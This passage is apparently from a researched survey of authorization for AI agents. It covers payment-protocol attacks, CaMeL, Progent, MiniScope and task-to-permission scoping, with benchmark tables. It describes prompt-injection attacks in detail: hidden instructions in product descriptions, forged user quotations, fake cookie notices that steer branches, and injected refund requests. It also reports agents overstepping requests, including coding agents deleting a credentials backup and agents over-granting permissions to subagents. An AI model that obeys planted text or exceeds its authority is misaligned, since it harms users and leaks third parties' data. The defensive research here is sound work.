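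The market is also in its "early days", according to Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, in The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. He says volumes grow every week but aren't yet significant.

### Attacks on AP2

Researchers have attacked AP2 mostly by influencing the agent before anyone signs. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on the first version of the protocol, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, compared with none of 10 without it. In six of the 10 trials with the instruction, the choice clearly contradicted the user's request. The signatures remained valid because the attack did not alter them.

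Debi and colleagues counted rankings rather than completed purchases. In this mode the user still had to approve the cart, so a user who had asked for a certain brand could have noticed the wrong one. In a separate test, a malicious user persuaded the system to reveal another customer's data in 2 of 10 trials.

When the user is away, nobody checks the cart. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined version 0.2 and catalogued 48 threats, rating eight of them high risk in at least one type of deployment. They demonstrated all eight on their own system because they could not find a complete public deployment.

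In one demonstration, a user wants one camera for at most 50 dollars. A dishonest merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need up to 80 dollars of "authorization headroom" and that the payee will be determined at checkout. The agent writes an open mandate with an 80-dollar limit and no restriction on the payee. The user sees these terms with the merchant's explanation and approves them. The merchant then charges 80 dollars for the same camera, the agent signs, and every check passes.

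The attack works only if a careless update has first weakened the instructions of the part of the agent that is supposed to compare the mandate with the user's request. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the approval screen show the exact maximum and reject one above the user's limit. To do this, the screen would need to get the 50-dollar limit from the user, not the agent. PAuth would work better here, as long as nobody had reworded the task, because the services would read "at most 50 dollars" in the user's own words and request confirmation of the extra 30.

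Some of the problems are in the checks themselves. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models AP2 and three other payment protocols in Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property of a model or finds a sequence of steps that violates it. It reports 40 previously undocumented problems, 10 of them in AP2. In one case, the user's mandate allows payments to a merchant whose identifier is blank. AP2's Python code then compares the name and website, so a different merchant with the same name and website passes. In another, the code accepts a payment for the wrong final cart if the calling program doesn't supply the cart it expects.

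Jiang and colleagues caution that their count doesn't represent proven weaknesses in live systems, which may have additional checks. The two problems above can be fixed simply by requiring an identifier and always comparing the final cart. The camera problem can't be fixed in the same way because no check failed.

### Why payments suit this approach

A payment has few parts, and a computer can check each one exactly, including whether the amount is 300 or 301 and whether the account number matches. If the employee had asked the agent to send the customer a sincere apology, a mail service could check the recipient but would have trouble judging whether the apology was sincere.

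A purchase also has a natural point for the check, because the merchant must settle on a final price before anyone can pay it. AP2 can therefore have the merchant sign the cart and tie the approval to the signed cart. When an agent reorganizes a shared folder, no other party presents it with a final version to sign.

The parties to a payment also have reasons to keep evidence, because someone bears the loss when a purchase goes wrong. In a dispute, AP2 lets them combine the mandates and receipts to show what the user and each of the others saw. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson notes that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. AP2 also starts with cards. Its official overview lists credit and debit cards for the first version, with bank transfers and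 digital currencies to follow.

Card companies also have an established body for agreeing on technical formats, EMVCo, which manages the chip card specifications. It has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the participants in a payment look up what the consumer authorized the agent to do, information they don't routinely exchange today.

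The 40-euro refund is one of the easier jobs for a service to check because it has most of these advantages. It has an order number, an amount and a customer who paid a known price, and the shop loses money if the agent gets it wrong.

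## Fourth view: limit what the agent can do, because no credential carries intent

Suppose the employee asks the agent to refund 40 euros on order 1182 and also to email the customer explaining what went wrong with the delivery. To find out, the agent reads the courier's log, which lists the name and address of everyone on the van's route that day. The customer's complaint ends with a request to include the whole route in the reply, and the agent includes it.

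The email goes to the right customer, about the right order, from an account that may email customers. Any credential for this task has to permit that email, so the mail service is right to accept it. A more exact permission could specify the recipient, but it couldn't specify the wording unless the employee wrote the email, and then the shop would have little reason to use an agent. The best argument for the fourth view is that when someone misleads an agent within its task, the agent's credential rightly allows the calls it makes.

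People who hold this view conclude that a credential can't prove purpose. Even if the employee has signed the task, whether a later call serves it depends partly on why the agent makes that call, and the agent can't reliably report its reason if a customer's email has just misled it. They would therefore restrict what the agent can do, and where its data can go, while it runs. Rashidi (2026) argues in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that an attacker who has taken over the model gains nothing "if the execution layer refuses the action regardless of intent".

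A restriction can still miss prohibited actions if it checks only part of a request. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a rule that checked a request's destination address but not its contents. In a test of 22 actions, the rule allowed all 14 legitimate ones and blocked 6 prohibited ones. It missed the other two, which were designed to fall in its blind spots. One of them sent a sensitive line of text to a permitted address.

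A check that reads the contents can catch some of these. But the neighbours' addresses are ordinary text, and each would be fine in an email to the person who lives there. They are wrong here because of where they came from and who is about to receive them.

### Planning before reading

*Information-flow control* is the technique of tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go. CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", applies it to agents. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025, building on a design with two language models that Simon Willison had proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how the parts fit together:

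1. A *privileged* model reads the employee's instruction, but none of the data, and writes the whole job as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second, *quarantined* model reads the text. It has no tools, and its answer goes into a variable that the privileged model never sees.
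4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. (CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, though they differ from Hardy's.)
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool examines the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

For the shop, the program might look like this:

```
complaint = read_complaint("1182")
log = read_courier_log("1182")
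create_refund(order="1182", amount=40)
reply = quarantined_model("Explain what went wrong.", complaint, log)
send_email(to=customer_of("1182"), body=reply)
```

A line in the complaint about a 400-euro refund on order 2207 can't add a call to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the complaint. The line can still influence the text of the reply.

If only the shop's staff may read the courier's log, the tags apply the same restriction to `reply`, which a model wrote from the log. The customer isn't a permitted reader, so the policy for sending email denies the call. But it would also deny a harmless reply saying that the van had broken down, because the tags track where the data came from, not what the words mean.

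*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two protections. *Control-flow integrity* means that untrusted data can't change which calls the program contains or their order. *Data-flow security* means that it can't manipulate the calls' arguments or the conditions that select a branch. Planning before reading untrusted data provides only control-flow integrity.

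Foerster and colleagues demonstrated the difference with an agent that operates a web browser. Its plan included closing any cookie notice, so they put a fake one inside an advertisement. The agent clicked on it and landed on the attacker's site without leaving its approved plan. They call this *branch steering*. A customer who falsely reports a damaged parcel does the same to a program that issues refunds for damaged parcels. Rajani and colleagues described this yes-or-no attack for ordinary programs.

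### The price in finished tasks

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that the original CaMeL system completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks. It attributes many of the failures to treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, later reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies on and off. They compared it with Randori, an agent of their own that also tracks data:

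| System and model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on, GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies off, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on, MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, tracking on, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

With the policies on, CaMeL's completion rate fell by almost half with both models, though sixteen tasks give only a rough estimate. The policies stopped the handful of attacks that still worked without them. That number was small partly because of the benchmark. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a call that would never appear in the plan, so planning first was usually enough. A shop that worries about the courier's log needs the policies, because that email is in the plan.

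Some tasks can't succeed under strict tracking. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, untrusted data has to determine the payment. Randori's planning model can therefore write an *endorsement*, an explicit exception that lets a specific untrusted value reach a sensitive tool. It does this before reading any outside data. When Garby and colleagues removed this option, completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with one model and from 31 to 26 with another.

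Both successful attacks on Randori went through such an exception. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The original CaMeL evaluation included a successful attack on the same task, which Debenedetti and colleagues excluded from the threats they meant to stop. Garby and colleagues see such cases as the "semantic limit" of information-flow defences. The tags can show that the file is untrusted, but the user has asked the agent to follow it anyway.

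They also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. But a program can change a variable only if the bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the unchanged variable reveals this even though it isn't marked as secret. Garby and colleagues avoid such leaks by using computer-checked proofs about their whole language.

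Even with no policies, writing the program before seeing the data hurts performance. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that CaMeL's programs often ran correctly but stopped too early, returning a list of emails or the contents of a bill with no answer or action for the user. Plans get much longer when the agent works through a screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo, and retained at most 57% of leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

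CaMeL reduces task completion less when the model is stronger. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on tasks in which one agent delegates work to several others. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Those two models also needed the protection less. Without CaMeL, attacks on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against relying on a good model alone, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed, and attackers who adapt have broken every leading model in large tests. They also found that untrusted text can get past CaMeL when one agent includes it in instructions to another.

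### Rules on every call

A less drastic approach leaves the agent's design alone and checks each call it makes. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. The checkpoint compares every call with a list of rules about tool names and arguments. In simplified form, the rules for the refund might be:

```
allow read_complaint    when order == "1182"
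allow read_courier_log  when order == "1182"
allow create_refund     when order == "1182" and amount <= 40
allow send_email        when to == "customer@mail.example"
```

Rules can also forbid calls, and these override rules that allow them. If no rule allows a call, the checkpoint blocks it and prompts the agent to try something else. The checkpoint doesn't use a language model to compare calls with the rules, so an injected instruction can't change how it applies them.

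A language model writes the rules from the user's request. It may also propose changes as the agent learns more, for example when an email with a to-do list shows that the job needs another tool. This is risky because an attacker may have written the email. Progent therefore uses a *solver*, a program that determines whether a logical formula can ever be true, to check whether each proposal would allow any call that the current rules forbid. If it would not, the change only narrows the agent's permissions and takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval.

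Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, another collection of attacks on agents. To simulate a careless user, they had the system approve every expansion automatically. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks and 70.3% of the ASB attacks succeeded. With it, the shares were 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the first set of rules alone brought the rate down to 2.5%, and a person who reviewed the rules and every expansion brought it to zero. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to do.

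These figures are better than CaMeL's, at least for usefulness, but they leave out an important group of attacks. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to book a particular hotel, arguing that even a person couldn't tell the planted information from the real thing. They state that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs. The email with the van's route is one of these, because it matches the last rule above, which doesn't restrict the body. Someone could add a pattern that the body must match, but the checkpoint has no information about which words came from the log. The best argument for the fourth view therefore also applies to Progent, one of its best-known tools.

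*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent doesn't address harmful text in an agent's answers, that its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that hostile text could cause an update to loosen those rules. The solver partly addresses the last objection because the rules can't be loosened without approval, but an approver can still approve a bad change.

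Rules that list forbidden actions are much weaker than Progent's approach of blocking by default. Rashidi's survey cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code, in which 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the type of bypass. The survey also notes that all the enforcement mechanisms it covers assume an honest policy author and don't address mistakes in the policy itself.

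### Will agents always fall for prompt injection?

CaMeL and Progent both try to keep untrusted text from directing the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this can't work in general, because agents often need to act on what they read. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email contains no hidden command, and the agent should pay only if the approval is real. A defence that ignores everything in emails will ignore real approvals.

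Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the sender, the receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it may pass. They apply the same five factors to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by falsifying one of them, for example by inventing an approval that would make the action appropriate if it were real.

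If an honest situation and an attack look identical to the agent, it acts with the same probability *p* in both. It then wrongly acts in the attack with probability *p* and wrongly refuses in the honest situation with probability 1 − *p*. These error rates add up to 1 whatever *p* is, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

In an accompanying experiment, one model wrote emails to an email assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. The model could revise each email up to 15 times, in three separate attempts. It got the assistant, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

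This is a problem for anyone who relies on the model's judgement, but it doesn't show that the attacks are unstoppable. The assistant could send email and was instructed to do so whenever it seemed appropriate. If the checkpoint's rules had been derived only from the user's request, such as "summarize what's pending in my legal review emails", it would have stopped the assistant from sending any of these emails, however convincing the forged quotation.

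The theorem is correct, but it applies only when there are two situations that the agent can't tell apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it doesn't show that every deployment has such a pair, and that verification can remove the ambiguity. If the agent can look up the department head's approval in the company's own system, it can tell the honest email from the forged one.

The paper gets from there to "always" by arguing that attackers can invent endless contexts, while each method of verification covers only some of them. This step is weaker, because an invented context matters only if the agent may act on it, and the shop controls that. The shop can decide that no refund depends on a claim it can't check. The forged approval then won't work, but some honest customers will wait longer for their money, which is the trade-off the theorem predicts.

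So the conclusion holds for an agent that must act alone on claims nobody can verify, as it does for a human clerk given a forged letter. We also can't tell from the theorem how often such cases come up or how much they cost. A shop might reasonably accept a few false damage claims at 40 euros each and still refuse to let an email authorize 400 euros.

### Informing a decision and granting authority

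A customer's email can be useful evidence without being an approval. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates this with an agent that has to send a report to a contact at a partner company. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob as well. Both texts are relevant to the task, but the directory only helps the agent make a choice the user has already authorized, while copying in Bob needs approval from someone with the authority to add recipients.

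A source can therefore be reliable and still lack the authority to make a decision. Zhou and Zhang also consider a source that may answer only yes or no when asked whether a draft is approved for release. The answer carries very little information, and an attacker can't hide an instruction in it, but a yes could still release a confidential document. Limiting the form of an answer doesn't establish that the source is authorized to give it.

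This handles the customer's claims in the shop example rather well. The agent may use "The parcel arrived damaged" in a decision that the employee has left open. With "Finance has approved 400 euros on order 2207", the customer is trying to grant authority, which a complaint can't do even if the statement is true. The agent can treat it as a reason to ask Finance. Most of the tricks in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment were claims of this kind, so a system that tracked each source's role could reject them without judging whether they were plausible.

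The distinction doesn't help with false claims. If the employee has said the customer's word is enough, a lie about the damage informs the decision just as the truth would.

### A 500-dollar cap and a 100-dollar request

Sharma and colleagues, who designed PAuth, object that a limit on an agent doesn't authorize everything within that limit. If a company caps its agent's payments at 500 dollars and a user tells the agent to pay 100, the cap doesn't entitle the agent to pay 499. They count CaMeL's and Progent's policies, like the cap, as access control, so a service would still have to establish what the user authorized for this one task.

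The objection about the cap is right, and it counts against the view that general limits are enough. It applies to CaMeL's policies, which govern a tool whatever the task. It applies less to Progent, whose main rules come from the user's request and could fix the payment at exactly 100 dollars. For a task like that, Progent and PAuth would do much the same thing in different places.

The two views do conflict over where the check should run. Progent's checkpoint and CaMeL's interpreter run on the agent's side. They protect the shop from its own agent, but an outside bank can't tell whether they are running. PAuth avoids this problem by running its check at the bank, but the bank sees only the calls that reach it, not what the agent read or where it sent the courier's log.

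They also differ over values that a model has to produce. PAuth has no rule for such a value and turns to the user, while Progent can let it through and CaMeL's answer depends on its tags. With the refund now conditional on damage, the three systems would probably handle the shop's problems like this:

| What goes wrong | PAuth, at the service | Progent, on each call | CaMeL, with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
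| An injected line requests 400 euros on order 2207 | Asks the employee | Refuses | Never makes the call |
| The email to the customer includes the van's route | Asks the employee, because a model wrote the text | Allows | Refuses, as it would any reply written from the log |
| The customer lies about the damage | Asks the employee | Allows | Allows or refuses true and false claims alike, depending on the policy |

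A sensible shop would combine them based on the information each side has. The payment service would check the order and the amount against the employee's request. The shop's software would track the courier's log and keep it out of emails to customers. A claim of damage would go to the warehouse or a person, unless the shop had decided that 40 euros was too little to justify the effort.

The combination works only if each limit reaches the component that has to enforce it. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential whose only restriction is "send mail". The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver any message to anyone. To prevent this, the credentials and checks must in practice allow only what the approved policy allows. In this case, the mail service would need to receive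 the recipient and content limits along with the credential, or another program would have to enforce them before the message reached the service.

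## Can a task be turned into exact permissions?

Stopping the 400-euro refund without blocking the 40-euro one requires turning the employee's message into a permission. The AIMS draft leaves that step out of scope. McGuinness assigns it to the authorization server, Sharma and colleagues assign it to a language model at each service, and Progent uses a model to write rules on the agent's side. The views disagree largely about how well this step can work.

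To turn a task into exact permissions, a system must take a task described in ordinary language and allow every call the task needs and no others. The permissions are too broad if they allow a call the task doesn't need, and too narrow if they block one it does. They can be both at once. For example, if the employee asked for a refund on a different order, permission to refund up to 100 euros on order 1128 allows a refund nobody wants and blocks the one the employee requested.

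| | "Refund 40 euros on order 1182" | "Sort out this customer's complaint" |
|---|---|---|
| Too much | Permission to create any refund | Permission to refund, send replacements and change addresses, when the customer only wanted a tracking number |
| Too little | Permission for the refund, but not to look up the payment it should go back to | Permission to read the complaint and pay a refund, when the customer wants a replacement |
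| Who knows the right answer in advance? | The employee, more or less | Possibly nobody, until someone reads the complaint |

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposed converting such instructions into structured permissions that software can read and people can audit. This involves working out which calls the task needs, which is the harder part, and then finding permissions that cover them.

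### Finding permissions for a known plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, have the agent submit a plan that lists the calls it intends to make. Their system, MiniScope, knows from each service's documentation which OAuth scopes allow which calls. It then solves a small optimization problem:

```
choose      a set of scopes
so that     every planned call is allowed by at least one of them
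minimizing  the total cost of the chosen scopes
```

The breadth of a scope is the number of different calls it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the lowest total breadth, because several scopes may allow the same call, as is true of 24 of the 37 calls in Google Calendar. If two planned calls each have their own scope that allows six calls, but a third scope allows eight calls including both of them, using the third scope alone gives a lower total breadth (eight instead of twelve).

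Ordinary software solves this exactly and adds only 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. Language models are less reliable at it. Zhu and colleagues gave several models the plan and the list of scopes for ten real applications, such as Gmail and Slack. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, while two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. When the proprietary models erred, they usually granted too much. GPT-5's answers allowed only 3% to 12% more calls on average than MiniScope's.

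People also make mistakes when turning a task into permissions. The researchers found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 kinds of call when 32 would have been enough. The extra calls let it change and delete emails, although the interface advertised only reading.

However, a solver can only choose from the scopes that a service offers. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) checked the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. Listing a user's Google Analytics account summaries takes one kind of call, but the two smallest permissions that allow it cover 73 and 148 kinds. Either permission therefore allows calls the task doesn't need, even if everyone understands the task perfectly.

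It may not even be clear which permission is smallest. Reading the metadata of a BigQuery project, in Google's data analysis service, requires one of these:

| Permission | Kinds of call it allows | Of those, calls that change something |
|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |

Neither permission includes everything the other allows. MiniScope would select `bigquery` because it allows fewer calls, while an administrator worried about damage might prefer the other permission. Xu found that about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had no single smallest permission, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates in real use could be quite different.

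Service providers can fix much of this by offering more exact permissions, as the shop's payment service could for refunds. But MiniScope does not check the plan, so if the agent has misread the order number, the solver will still find the smallest permission that allows the wrong refund.

### Working out what the task needs

*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can judge whether an agent's requests fit its task. A trusted proxy sends the user's original words to the authorization server, so the agent can't rewrite them. When the agent requests a tool, a model at the server reads the task and the tool's description and decides whether they match.

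No suitable test data existed, so the researchers built a dataset called ASTRA from 12 public MCP servers. They selected sets of one, two or three tools and had GPT-4o write tasks that required the tools without asking for them directly. This produced 1,056 tasks for each set size. They then mixed correct tool requests with incorrect ones, most of which came from the same server as the right tool and so looked plausible. GPT-4o also made the decisions, with these results on the test data:

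| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools approved | Approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% | 93% |
| Two | 86% | 82% | 89% |
| Three | 72% | 57% | 81% |

Both errors became more common as the number of tools grew, but granting too little increased much faster. Each tool needs its own approval, so a task with more tools has more chances for a mistake. When the researchers combined the decisions for each tool, the rate of wrongful refusals reached 78% for three-tool tasks.

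The model did better on three-tool tasks from Toucan, a public dataset, where it approved 86% of the needed tools. El Helou and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, because Toucan's tasks often list actions that each clearly match a tool, while ASTRA's require the model to infer more. "Refund 40 euros on order 1182" is closer to Toucan's wording, and "Sort out this customer's complaint" is vaguer than the tasks in either dataset.

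GPT-4o is an old model, and a later system did much better on ASTRA. *CAPMAS* (2026) trains a small language model to match tasks with permissions, then grants a fixed number of the closest matches. On ASTRA and another dataset, more than 90% of tasks could receive every permission they needed while the system withheld over 99.5% of those available. The number available ranged from 1,217 to 3,176, so the system granted at most 6 at the low end and 15 at the high end. But a system that always grants six permissions gives five extra to a task that needs only one, and a task that needs eight can't succeed.

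*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured the trade-off between the two errors. It used 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the other 100. Both models gave a confidence value for each permission, and the system granted the permission if that value passed a threshold.

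| Threshold | RoBERTa: tasks with every needed permission | RoBERTa: excess risk | Haiku: tasks with every needed permission | Haiku: excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 73% | 0.42 | 78% | 0.67 |
| Recommended | 79% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.91 |
| Loosest | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |

"Excess risk" adds up the unneeded permissions for each task, counting the most dangerous three times and the least dangerous once. The 15 permissions have a total weight of 31.

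Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lack a permission they need, and the average precision of the grants should be at least 0.90. No threshold met both conditions with either model. The excess permissions were concentrated in a few types, especially reading databases, so special rules could remove many of them. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve types, which makes them harder to fix.

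The system was still far better than a service account with every permission enabled. Limits for each department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions, and adding the trained model raised this to 84.4%. That figure overstates the improvement because it includes permissions that the system wrongly removed. Even so, a shop can benefit from narrower permissions that aren't exact.

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a more cautious model would not solve the problem. It had models read 120 command-line tasks and write down, before starting, which files an agent should be able to read, change or run. (Its benchmark is also called AuthBench but is unrelated to PAuth's.) According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), even frontier models left out permissions the work needed while granting unused or sensitive ones. Making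 such a model stricter would remove some of the excess permissions but prevent even more tasks from being completed.

### Training an agent to grant less

An agent that hands work to subagents has to make the same judgement about them. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested 12 models as managers in 41 scenarios and found that less than half of the file access each model granted was necessary.

*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tries to train this habit. Records of successful work are poor training material because they show which files a subagent opened, not which ones it needed. The researchers therefore started with Agent Skills, which are packages of instructions for a kind of job, including what each step requires. From these, a model wrote tasks with detailed procedures, and an agent carried them out, granting each subagent the access its step required. The same model then judged the results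 without seeing the procedures and kept 2,871 of 4,413 runs. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3.5 on these runs with the procedures removed, so the models had to infer the permissions from the task alone.

Here are the results for the larger version on ClawArena-Team:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Granted tools that were necessary | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Granted file access that was necessary | 35.4% | 59.5% |
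| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

In one scenario, a subagent had to compare two satellite images. The untrained model gave it the whole image folder and three tools. The trained model gave it the two images, one metadata file and one tool for reading them.

The results show that permissions can get narrower without a loss of completed work. The higher completion rate doesn't show that narrow permissions help agents finish their work, because the training runs were also examples of tasks done well, and the model may have become better at the tasks. About 40% of the file access was still unnecessary after training, and the precision figures don't count missing permissions.

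### Plans that change during the work

Better training doesn't help when the right permissions depend on facts that nobody has yet. Suppose the agent receives permission to read a complaint and pay a refund. The complaint turns out to be about a parcel that went to an old address, and the customer wants the goods, not the money. The agent now needs permission to change the address and order a replacement. The original permissions were reasonable, but they were chosen before the agent had read the complaint. PAuth reports the same difficulty, with only 71 of its 100 tasks going through as first worded, before the missing details were added.

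Users also don't always state what they don't want done. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to tidy up a folder that contained two junk files, some project files and an old backup of credentials. Three of four coding agents deleted the backup. The paper counts this as going beyond the request, which seems right, but the user hadn't ruled it out.

The system could delay granting permissions until it has more information, but by then the agent may have read an attacker's text. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), avoids this by setting an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any project files. This prevents hidden instructions in those files from raising the limit, but it also prevents the limit from rising when the files reveal a legitimate need. Zhou and Zhang conclude that delegation needs a permission scope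 that someone can verify and rules for maintaining that scope as the work changes.

A shop could deal with incomplete plans in several ways.

MiniScope starts with no permissions and asks the user whenever a new plan needs more. In one example, a user wants the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterward. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope asks the user for full access to Gmail. The user notices that this is odd and refuses.

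Asking users to confirm requests takes their attention. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to an agent using Gmail, and the simulated users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of them, depending on their habits. A user who always chose "Always allow" soon saw no more questions, but also lost the protection the questions provided. Real users may be less patient than the simulated ones.

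Asking also requires the agent to recognize that it lacks a permission. *Permission Denied* (2026) restricted coding agents' network access, file access and system privileges without telling the agents. Blocked agents tended to keep working until they ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. A refusal should therefore specify the missing permission and how to request it.

**The agent could get permissions in stages**, first to read the complaint and then to do whatever the complaint requires. Several small grants might add up to more access than a single well-chosen one. Xu tested this on 23,448 artificial workflows of two to eight calls to Google services. Choosing the narrowest permission at each step led to the smallest total in 98.8% to 99.5% of them. Google's scopes are unusually fine-grained, so results might be worse for other services, but the accumulation looks like a minor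 problem.

The larger problem is that a person or software has to decide at every stage whether to grant the next request. If a person decides, this is the same as asking again. If software decides, it does so after the agent has read the complaint, so it has to judge whether the request comes from a real need or an injected instruction. Earlier permissions should also expire, since the agent would otherwise hold all of them by the end.

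**One approach is to allow wide reading but restrict changes.** The agent could read the order, the photographs and the courier's log without asking permission, then request permission for one exact change, since by then it would know the order number and the amount. If Railway had enforced this rule, it would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because deleting a volume is a change.

Reading can also do harm. The agent that emailed the van's route to a customer needed only to read the courier's log and send an ordinary email. Noyan puts reading a database in the most dangerous of his three groups. For the complaint, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent read this customer's records but not other customers' data, and to require a separate permission for each refund or replacement. The agent would sometimes be unable to find out what happened to a parcel, and an employee would have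 to look.

### Benchmarks and a real help desk

A benchmark needs a correct answer for each task, so researchers tend to choose tasks that have one. Xu points out that FORTIS, a benchmark of excessive permissions, arranges its tools so that each task has a single smallest choice, and that another benchmark discards ambiguous cases. Even with this help, ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed substantial excess permissions on FORTIS, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

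Other experiments skip the step of translating a task into permissions. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* uses ready-made lists, so its experiment shows how well a service can enforce a correct permission but not whether a system can find one.

Real tasks are often vaguer. An employee may write only "Can you fix this one?" and expect the agent to know which customer they mean. Real tasks can also need more tools. ASTRA stops at three because the researchers found that tasks became less realistic with more than four, but sorting out a complaint could easily involve six. The number of available tools is growing too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. No shop will connect all of these, but even a few hundred would include many with similar descriptions.

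In other respects, a help desk is easier than a benchmark. It handles the same kinds of request every day, and its support agent may need only a few dozen tools. The shop can write a refund form with fields for the order and the amount, so a model only has to fill in two values. It can't write a form for every complaint, but it can cover the common ones and send the rest to a person.

### A test on real requests

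A convincing test would use several hundred real help desk requests, in the employees' own words, with the tools the agent had. Researchers would run each request twice in a copy of the shop's systems, once with the agent's usual broad access and once with the permissions granted by the system being tested, including any it added later. The difference in completed requests would show how often that system granted too little access.

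To find out how often it granted too much, the researchers could borrow a method from *Aletheia* (2026), which tests permissions for coding agents. *Aletheia* removes one permission, runs the same task again from the same starting point, and checks whether the result still passes the same tests. If it does, the agent didn't need the permission. The researchers would have to repeat each run, because an agent may succeed by luck. They would also have to try removing permissions together. If the agent can look up an order with either of two permissions, each seems unnecessary when removed alone, but the agent still needs one of them. For open-ended complaints, the employee who made the request would have to judge the result.

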